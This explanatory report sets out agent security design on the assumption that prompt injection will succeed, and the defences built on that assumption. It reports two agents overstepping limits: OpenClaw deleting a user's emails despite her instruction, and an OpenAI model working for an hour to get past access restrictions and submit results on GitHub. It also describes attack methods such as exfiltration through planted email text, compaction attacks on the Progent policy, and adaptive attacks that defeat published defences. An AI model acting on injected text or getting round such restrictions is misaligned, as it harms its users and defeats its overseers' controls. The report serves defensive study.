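# Designing agent security on the assumption that the model can be prompt-injected

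## What is prompt injection, and what does it mean to assume it will succeed?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. If the model only writes replies, a successful attack produces a bad reply, but if the software also lets the model send email, change files or move money, the attacker gains some of those powers. Nobody has found a form of training or filtering that stops every such attack, so much of the research since 2024 assumes that an injection will at some point succeed and looks for designs that limit the damage.

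### How a tool-using agent works

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. An agent is a language model in a loop with ordinary software, called the harness, which prepares the model's input and acts on its output. The input, or context, comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which describes the agent's job and its rules. The user adds a request. The harness adds a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. A tool for sending email, for instance, takes a recipient, a subject and a body.

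The model cannot send an email itself. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. It emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness reads the request, runs the corresponding code and puts the result into the context. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process, in which the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the call's output, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call.

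This arrangement lets the harness refuse any tool call before it has an effect. It also creates the weakness that attackers use, because the system prompt, the user's request and the text of a web page that a tool has just fetched all reach the model as one stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers can put markers around the parts, but the model has no separate input for instructions and cannot reliably tell them from data.

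### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate an English passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later the software developer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs part of that input as a further command. The standard remedy is to fix the command's structure before the visitor's text goes in. Willison hoped that model makers could offer something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post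 saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current model architectures.

In Goodside's examples, the user submitted the text containing the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can instead plant instructions in material that an application later retrieves for someone else, without having access to the application. They demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. An attacker might leave the text on a public page, send it by email, or get a user to copy and paste it. One threat they foresaw was a personal assistant that follows instructions in an email to look up private data and send it out.

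*AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by which of the agent's inputs the attacker alters. The agent's next action depends on four inputs: the system instructions, the user's request, the session history and the content retrieved from outside. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and alters the request. In indirect prompt injection, the request is honest and the attacker alters the retrieved content. The indirect form is more serious for agents with tools, because the person whose files and money are at stake has done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not even have to ask for anything.

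### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice runs a small company and has an assistant of this kind, which can read her inbox and files, fetch web pages, send email from her address and pay invoices from the company's account. She asks it to summarise her new mail and pay whatever is due. One message, from a stranger, looks like an ordinary business enquiry, but it also contains instructions to the assistant in text that her mail program does not display. The stranger wants the assistant to make a payment to his bank account and to send a confidential contract from Alice's files to an address he controls. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

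The model first makes a call to read the inbox. The harness runs it and returns the messages, including the stranger's instructions. Alice asked for her mail to be read, so nothing has gone wrong yet, but the context now contains text from the developer, Alice and the stranger. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, its next call opens the contract and the following one emails him the contents. Both calls are well formed and use tools that Alice chose to provide, and the mail server receives what looks like any other message from her account.

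### What the attacker can and cannot do

A claim that a design is secure means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe the threat model they consider standard in this literature. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, meaning any source that someone other than the user or developer can write to. He knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep revising his text to get past them. He cannot change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the software layer that enforces the rules.

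So the stranger can subscribe to the same assistant, practise on it for a month and then send Alice forty emails, but he cannot log in as Alice or edit the harness.

According to *Kairos* (2026), such an attacker may want to exfiltrate data, or to get an untrusted value into an argument that should come from a trusted source, such as the account number on a payment. He may also want to make a change that no trusted person requested, or to gain a foothold that lasts into later sessions, for example through the assistant's stored notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can observe: one sees only the calls that go through, another can also time the agent's steps, and a third learns which requests the system refused. An error message that reaches the attacker can help him plan his next attempt.

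The trusted base is everything the attacker cannot tamper with, and a security guarantee holds only while that remains true. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) lists five parts: the component that checks tool calls, the policy it applies, the code of the tools, the software that tracks untrusted data, and the channel through which a person approves actions. Alice's own request usually counts as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this can be a mistake, because a user may paste in text that a stranger wrote.

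These threat models also exclude some harms. *Kairos* leaves out damage done through the agent's written reply alone, and Aljumaily and colleagues leave out denial of service and covert channels, which leak information through something like timing. Alice could lose a customer because of a false summary of her mail, and a design could allow this and still meet all its stated guarantees.

### The design assumption

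Assuming that prompt injection will succeed means that once the model has read untrusted content, designers treat its next output as if the attacker had chosen it and ask what the worst result would be.

Aljumaily and colleagues include this assumption in their tests, which use five attackers of increasing strength. The weakest makes naive attempts, and the next three claim false authority, disguise their text or adapt to the defence. The strongest is a fully compromised model, which obeys the attacker with probability 1 and works through every attack in the library. *CONTINUITY* (2026) likewise assumes in every attack scenario that the planner, the model that selects actions, is compromised. It distinguishes three events: the model proposes an action, a security control admits it, and the action takes effect in the outside world. Only harmful effects count as failures of the system. If the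 model proposes emailing the contract but the harness refuses, the injection has worked on the model without harming Alice.

The phrase "as if the attacker had chosen it" can mislead, because the model can put the contract into a tool call even though the stranger has never seen it. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the model may follow instructions in any text it has read, and its later tool calls can use everything the agent remembers, including secrets. The worst case therefore combines the attacker's aims with the model's knowledge. The paper formalizes this case but leaves to future work a more hostile model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret or the monitor's response.

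Alice can work out what is at risk by going through her assistant's tools one at a time. If the assistant could only read, it would expose nothing to the stranger, because whatever it read would stay with her. Once it can also email any address, everything it can read is at risk. Fetching web pages can expose data too, because each request goes to whoever runs the site and can carry data with it. The payment tool puts at risk whatever the bank will let the assistant spend. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, measures the impact of an injection the same way in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Removing the payment tool would limit that worst case, but adding another rule to the system prompt would not, because the assumption is that the model may ignore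 it.

Designers can assume that prompt injection will succeed without claiming that most attacks do. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, by now an older model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some targets evidently held out much better than others. Still, an attacker with a hundred tries had better than even odds, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

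Such rates also vary widely between tests. Without defences, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B obeyed the injected instruction in 86% of the attack episodes that Aljumaily and colleagues ran. Narisetty and colleagues measured a mean attack success rate of 25.8% for the same model on AgentDojo, a widely used suite of agent tasks with planted injections. The two experiments used different tasks and attacks and counted success somewhat differently. A designer cannot know in advance which figure will apply to the stranger's emails. Assuming a 100% success rate removes the need to guess, but the resulting design will sometimes restrict a model that would have behaved well.

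### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers called a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into machine instructions, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

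The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request.

Alice's assistant is in much the same position. The stranger can only write to her, but the assistant can access her files and bank account. Its tool call for sending an email has fields for the recipient and the text, but none for whose wish it carries out. Hardy could redesign his system so that each request carried the right authority, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so focuses on limiting what a confused one can do.

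### How common injections are

Google (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers looked for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to get an agent to delete the files on its user's machine. These were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

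Google also reported a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The increase is evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter an attack.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about ten per million addresses. Site operators had placed four fifths of these on their own sites, often to deter scrapers. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 were meant to extract data. The researchers also tested injections on 13 models, and the highest compliance rate was 8%, among the smaller models.

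Attackers have more to gain where strangers' text regularly reaches an agent with real privileges. This happens on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Anyone with an account can file a report, and the project's own agents often read it while holding credentials that can alter the code. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 2,281 pieces of such text addressed to AI systems. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items searched. But more than half of the 43 targeted the maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. One tried to make an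 agent on a Google project expose its access token. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

All three counts can miss attacks. Google and Khodayari et al. both started from lists of known phrases, which miss attacks worded in new ways. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including most social media. None of the studies covers private email, which is how the stranger reaches Alice.

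## What is the difference between enforcing a rule and telling the model the rule?

Suppose Alice decides that her assistant must never email anyone outside the company. She could write this rule in the system prompt, or have the harness check every recipient against a list of company addresses and block messages to anyone else. With a well-behaved model, she would see no difference. The line in the system prompt is guidance, which works only if the model understands and follows it. The address check is enforcement, which happens outside the model and has the same effect whatever the model outputs.

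Designers can test a measure by replacing the model with an adversary who sees the same context and can output anything, then checking whether the rule still holds. The adversary can read Alice's line in the system prompt and email the stranger anyway. With the address check in place, he can still write the tool call, but the harness will not send the message.

Let x be the model's context, y its output, and e(y) the effect on the outside world after the harness and other software have processed y. Let F be the set of effects the rule forbids. Telling the model the rule changes x, which at best lowers the probability that e(y) is in F. Enforcing the rule changes e so that e(y) is outside F for every possible y. The rule then holds no matter which outputs an attacker's text makes more likely.

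In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model never to do something also gives only a probability that it will comply, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. They compare such a model with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as code, and ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a bit that worked only some of the time. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can search for inputs that it misjudges.

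### The reference monitor

Alice's address check is a simple reference monitor, a component that checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in 1972, and Narisetty and colleagues apply his three requirements to agents. The monitor must run on every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

Alice could fail to meet any of these. If her assistant can also run programs, it might contact a mail server directly, and the check on the email tool would never run. If the assistant can edit the folder that holds the list of company addresses, the model can add the stranger to the list. A programmer can read the few lines of code that make the comparison, but nobody can verify a language model that way.

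A monitor also needs to receive requests in a form that identifies the action. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A policy about screen positions would make no sense, since the same click might send an email or close a window. They describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages between the browser and the website, which identify the action regardless of which buttons the agent pressed.

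In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for designing protection mechanisms, and Narisetty and colleagues pick out four that apply to agents. One is complete mediation, which means checking every access, as Anderson also required. Another is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design simple so that people can find its faults. A third is fail-safe defaults, which means refusing whatever the policy does not explicitly permit. Alice should therefore list the addresses that the assistant may write to, because a list of forbidden addresses would miss the stranger's next one. If the list fails to load, the assistant should not be able to send anything.

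The fourth principle, least privilege, means giving a component only the access its task needs. This is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary phone app, whose developer knows its purpose and can declare its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent asked to comment on one report in a software project. It only needs permission to open that report and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the report, the agent no longer needs write access. Somebody has to turn each new request into a policy, and by then the model's context may already contain a stranger's text.

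### Applying the test

The table applies the test to ten measures that Alice might use. The test is to work out what an adversary could do in the model's place, assuming the surrounding software works as intended.

| Measure | What the adversary could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition in the system prompt | Ignore it | Guidance |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | Obey the text inside them | Guidance |
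| Asking the model to check its own action | Declare the action safe | Guidance |
| A second model as judge, with power to block | Look for an action that the judge wrongly approves | Borderline |
| A confirmation tool that the model is told to call | Make the payment without calling it | Guidance |
| A confirmation that the harness forces | Request a bad payment and hope that Alice approves it | Enforces "no payment without approval" |
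| A tool that is absent | Ask for it, with no effect | Enforcement, if no other tool can do the same thing |
| A credential limited to certain files | Request other files, which the file service refuses | Enforces the limit on files |
| A spending cap in the payment service | Spend up to the cap | Enforces the cap |
| A database query filtered by the user's own rights | Read anything that the user may read | Enforces the user's access rights |

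The judge is a borderline case. If the harness enforces the rule that no tool call runs without the judge's approval, the adversary cannot bypass the judge. But the judge is itself a language model, and the adversary may have influenced the text it reads. The rule Alice cares about, that no harmful action takes place, therefore still depends on a model's answer, which may be wrong.

With a forced confirmation, Alice decides instead of the judge. The assistant cannot pay anyone until she approves, but she might approve a payment to the stranger, especially if she sees only the model's description of it. The harness can reduce this risk by showing her the account number and amount from the tool call. If the model is merely given a confirmation tool and told to use it, the adversary can get it to skip the confirmation.

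A measure that enforces one rule may do nothing for another. A £500 cap in the payment service guarantees that Alice loses no more than £500, but it allows a £400 payment to the stranger. The same cap written in the system prompt guarantees nothing. Filtering a database query by Alice's rights keeps other people's records from her assistant, but the assistant can still read the confidential contract because Alice is entitled to read it. Removing the email tool will not keep the contract private if the assistant can put the contract's text into a web request.

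### Rules that fail without an attacker

Guidance can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", as Windows Central reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails, which the agent made despite her instruction to seek approval and her repeated commands to stop.

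Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the harness usually has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. Yue's approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether she had missed any.

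Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it for suggestions under nearly the same instruction. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers restated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the failure, though this model sometimes broke the rule even right after a reminder.

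In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted user instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. They had built many of these conversations by joining unrelated ones, which may have made the task harder than usual. But even with 126 constraints from real software reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that they usually have a fixed goal and give the agent files it can reread after compaction, whereas in real sessions many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation. When the researchers compacted real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In an experiment with three rules, about one was missing after the first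 compaction and about two after the tenth.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models with a rule in view, with no rule, and after compaction had replaced the earlier context with a summary. Each of nine tasks set a rule, such as a ban on emailing outside the company, and ended with a request to break it. The models carried out the forbidden action in 47% of episodes with no rule, in none with the rule in view, and in 30% after compaction. Chen also swapped summaries between models and found that how often a model broke the rules depended largely on the summary it was given. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with those written by DeepSeek's model.

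Chen also tested a simple remedy, in which the harness puts the rule back into the context after each compaction, and the models again broke no rules. They also never broke the restored rule in a larger run of 270 episodes, though the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate extends to 1.4%. This method enforces the rule's presence in the context, but the model can still disobey it. Chen found no decay when the rule was in a system message that compaction left alone, so Alice's own rule would be safer there than in her conversation with the assistant.

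A model that has been told a rule sometimes follows a conflicting instruction instead. OpenAI reports that it told one of its models to post the results of an internal evaluation only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way through the restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had also tried to submit results but gave up without finding the hole, which made the restrictions seem to work. A model's lack of persistence doesn't count as protection under the adversary test, so the restrictions would have failed it all along.

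### When the policy comes from a model's summary

Compaction can undermine an enforcement mechanism too, if the mechanism takes its policy from the conversation. Progent, for instance, uses a language model to read the user's request and write a policy listing the tools and arguments the task needs. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against that policy. An adversary who controlled the agent could not get past the check, but he might get what he wants if he can influence the text the policy is based on.

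In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message, where Progent looks for the user's request.

In the main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the transfer because the user asked only for information. When the conversation is then compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The user next says "continue", and Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits the transfer. Progent enforces this policy correctly, so the payment goes through.

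For these experiments, the researchers changed Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas its own integrations write one per session. They did this because the agent completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions with a single fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. The results apply to systems that update their policy as the conversation continues. A fixed policy would avoid this failure but make the agent much less useful.

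They ran the attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the small model gpt-4o-mini as both agent and summariser. When the summary was presented as a user message, the new policy allowed the attacker's transfer in 17 of 30 runs. When the same summary was presented as tool output, the policy allowed the transfer in none of 28 runs. In a wider set of 100 cases, the attacker's action succeeded after compaction in 31 with Progent and in 33 with no defence.

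Newer models wrote better summaries, but an attacker could still exploit them. These models flagged injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, and the resulting policies seldom included that number. The researchers then replaced the instruction with plain data. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said, and the attacker's notice stated a different account without telling anyone to do anything. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when gpt-4o wrote the summary, and in 59% when the newer gpt-5.5 did. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

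Fei and colleagues prove that no summariser can solve this problem completely by reading text. Let p_L be the probability that the policy accepts an account number from a legitimate notice, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged notice. For any system that sees only the text, p_L − p_A is at most the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts, which is 0 when the two have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. If the attacker can imitate the landlord's notices perfectly, the distance is 0, so the system must accept forged notices at the same rate as genuine ones and can refuse every forgery only by refusing every genuine notice.

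Compaction also weakened two of the measures in the table. Before compaction, the judge model AlignmentCheck flagged the attacker's transfer in all but 2 of 40 cases. Afterwards, it compared the transfer with the summary instead of the user's request, and allowed it in 42 of 180 cases when the summary had kept the account number. Delimiters stopped working when the summary moved outside them. The agent made the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 cases when the summary appeared in the user's place, but in 5 of 64 when the same text arrived as marked tool output.

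The remedy gives the agent and the policy-writing model different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives, and copies the tagged messages word for word when it compacts the rest of the conversation into a summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy-writing model receives only the tagged messages. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the policy defaults to an empty one that permits no tool calls.

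In 40 attacked episodes, 7 of the attacker's actions succeeded without this arrangement and none succeeded with it, as long as the agent was reading the summary. Five or six of the policies would still have allowed the attacker's action, because the user had not said who should receive the payment or message. The agent completed 9 tasks with neither change, 19 with the gate and the summary delivered as tool output, and 27 in conversations that had not been compacted. These results all come from replayed benchmark sessions, and no one has yet built the gate into a working product.

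### Advice from SANS and AWS

Industry advice now makes the same distinction. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote a chapter on agents with three AWS specialists for the institute's 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook. Their central claim is "The model is never the control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend that a company filter database results by the user's permissions before the data reaches the model's context. An agent should not be able to open a record that its user cannot open in the normal application.

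Rittenhouse and Johnson also want a policy engine to examine each tool call and refuse it by default, which they call the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. This applies the old principle of fail-safe defaults at the point where the harness receives a tool call. Much of their other advice concerns detection, such as collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms. An alarm can only limit the damage from an action the policy has already allowed.

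*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises AWS's advice to the US standards agency NIST, recommends starting with deterministic controls outside the agent and using classifiers and other model-based filters as a complement. In *Agentic security*, AWS adds that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. AWS sells products that provide such controls, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them, though researchers with nothing to sell have reached the same conclusion.

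AWS also suggests that specialised AI agents might one day replace some of the deterministic controls, because they could make better decisions than people managing complicated rules. Such an agent might well make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests, but it would be another model deciding what to allow, and an attacker could try to fool it.

### What guidance is good for

Alice should still put her rule in the system prompt. In Chen's tests, stating the rule reduced violations from 47% of episodes to none while the rule stayed in the model's context. Most of her assistant's work will involve no attacker, and a rule that works almost every time will prevent many ordinary mistakes. Instructions can also prevent some mistakes that her enforced limits allow. For example, a £500 cap allows a £400 payment to the wrong supplier, but telling the assistant to compare each invoice with the original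 order may prevent it.

Telling the model about an enforced rule also makes the agent more useful. If the assistant knows that it cannot email outside the company, it can send a draft to a colleague who can forward it. Otherwise it may write the message, have it refused, and retry several times before giving up. If the harness asks Alice to approve certain actions, a model that understands what she wants will send her fewer requests that she would reject.

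Guidance and training can cover cases that nobody thought to write a rule for. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The models had already learned to refuse many requests that violated those norms, so losing the written rule made less difference.

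An agent also has to handle new information as it works. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to summarise one software report finds that it depends on another, and decides to summarise both. The user would probably welcome this, even though text in the report changed the agent's task. Alice's assistant will face many similar choices. If a supplier writes that its office will be closed on Friday, the assistant should probably move a delivery, but if the supplier writes that its bank account has changed, the assistant should ask Alice first. Alice can enforce a check on the new bank account, but she cannot write a policy for every message that might call for judgement.

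## Why can better training, prompts and filters not carry the guarantee?

SQL injection used to be a common way to break into websites. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare. But its cure relies on a separation between commands and data that language models lack, so developers can't assume that prompt injection will also become rare as models get better at ignoring strangers' instructions or filters get better at removing them.

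### The cure for SQL injection

A database reads each command with a parser, a program that uses the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are instructions and which are values. SQL injection works because the parser reads a website visitor's text as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text, such as a customer's name, and the database parses the command before putting the text in the gap. By then the command's structure is fixed, so the database can only compare the text with the names on file, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack.

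Narisetty and colleagues list other vulnerabilities with the same cause. For example, attackers used to hide scripts in text that websites displayed to other visitors, and sites contained the problem by encoding the text so that browsers would show it instead of running it. Programmers made progress on these vulnerabilities by separating code from data; better detection of malicious input was never enough. Prompt injection is the only entry on the list without a fix, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

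David C likewise argues in a December 2025 article that training a model to rank its instructions, or marking text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and he warns against products that claim to stop it. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

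This argument is about current models, and a different architecture, such as the one in *ASIDE* (2025), might weaken it. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so a word in a retrieved document has a different embedding from the same word in an instruction. The resulting models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. But the rotation only gives the network information about where a word came from, and training determines how the network uses it, whereas a database always treats the values supplied to a parameterised query as data.

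Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect Alice. The text of an invoice has to influence the payment, so her assistant could still pay a forged invoice that contained no instructions.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Let g(s, d) be the distribution of a model's outputs when it receives the instruction s and the data d. Take a short request x, called a probe, and add it first to the data and then to the instruction. The separation score is the average difference between the two output distributions:

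sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Here D measures how much two distributions differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score 0.

Nobody can compute this score directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The practical version uses probes whose answers are easy to spot. In one test, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The practical score is the share of probes the model leaves unanswered in the data, counting only those it answers when they are placed in the instruction.

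Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 such tests and ran them on nine models, which are now old. None achieved high separation. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples) either helped little or made the model less useful. One example shows that this failure doesn't need an attacker. The researchers told Microsoft's Phi-3 to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. A friendly message about a team event asked the reader to send a confirmation, and the model sent one.

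### How the defences work

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into those that try to stop the model from obeying an injection and those that try to detect it.

The easiest way to influence the model is through its prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish the user's instructions from retrieved text, and tells the model what the markers mean. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it.

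Developers can also train a model to rank its instructions so that the system prompt takes priority over text from sources such as web pages. OpenAI used this method, called an instruction hierarchy, in GPT-4o-mini.

StruQ and SecAlign combine training with markers. Both reserve special tokens to mark the boundaries between instruction, data and response, and software removes those tokens from incoming data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. StruQ fine-tunes the model on examples with and without injected instructions, so that it learns to follow only what appears in the instruction section. SecAlign trains the model on examples with injected instructions to prefer a response that follows the intended instruction over one that follows the injected instruction.

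Detectors are meant to find an attack before it does harm. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Attention Tracker monitors the main model for signs that its attention has shifted from the user's instruction to one in the data. DataSentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the string is missing from the output. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call, the content it was reading probably caused the call.

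### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack they expected to work well against it. Their programs repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

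Two of the twelve defenses are against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The automated attacks succeeded against these at least 96% of the time. The table gives the results for the other ten.

| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Every case tested |
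| MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor, from Google | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against the prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those attacks predated the defences, so the low rates were evidence only that the defences stopped known attacks.

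The rows do not form a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, and those tests differed. StruQ's, for example, only checked whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase. The researchers also gave themselves advantages that the stranger might lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score after every attempt. They set no tight limit on computing power, arguing that a defence that can be broken by a day's computing on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way that cryptography is.

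Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Jia and colleagues measured how well a model performed the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a simple prewritten attack, the defences StruQ and SecAlign reduced a Llama 3 model's score from 0.52 to 0.03 and 0.06 respectively. When the researchers used an optimiser to tune the attack text to each defence, the scores rose to 1.00 for StruQ and 0.46 for SecAlign. On a second benchmark, made from multiple-choice exam questions, they reached 1.00 and 0.88. These results come from only 50 and 25 pairs of tasks, and the optimiser needs the model's weights, which the stranger would not have if Alice used a commercial model.

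The defences also made the model worse at ordinary work. Its score on clean tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. GPT-4o-mini, with its instruction hierarchy, kept its ability but gained little protection. It did the attacker's tasks about as well as the clean ones, scoring 0.71 and 0.73 on clean tasks from the two benchmarks and 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks.

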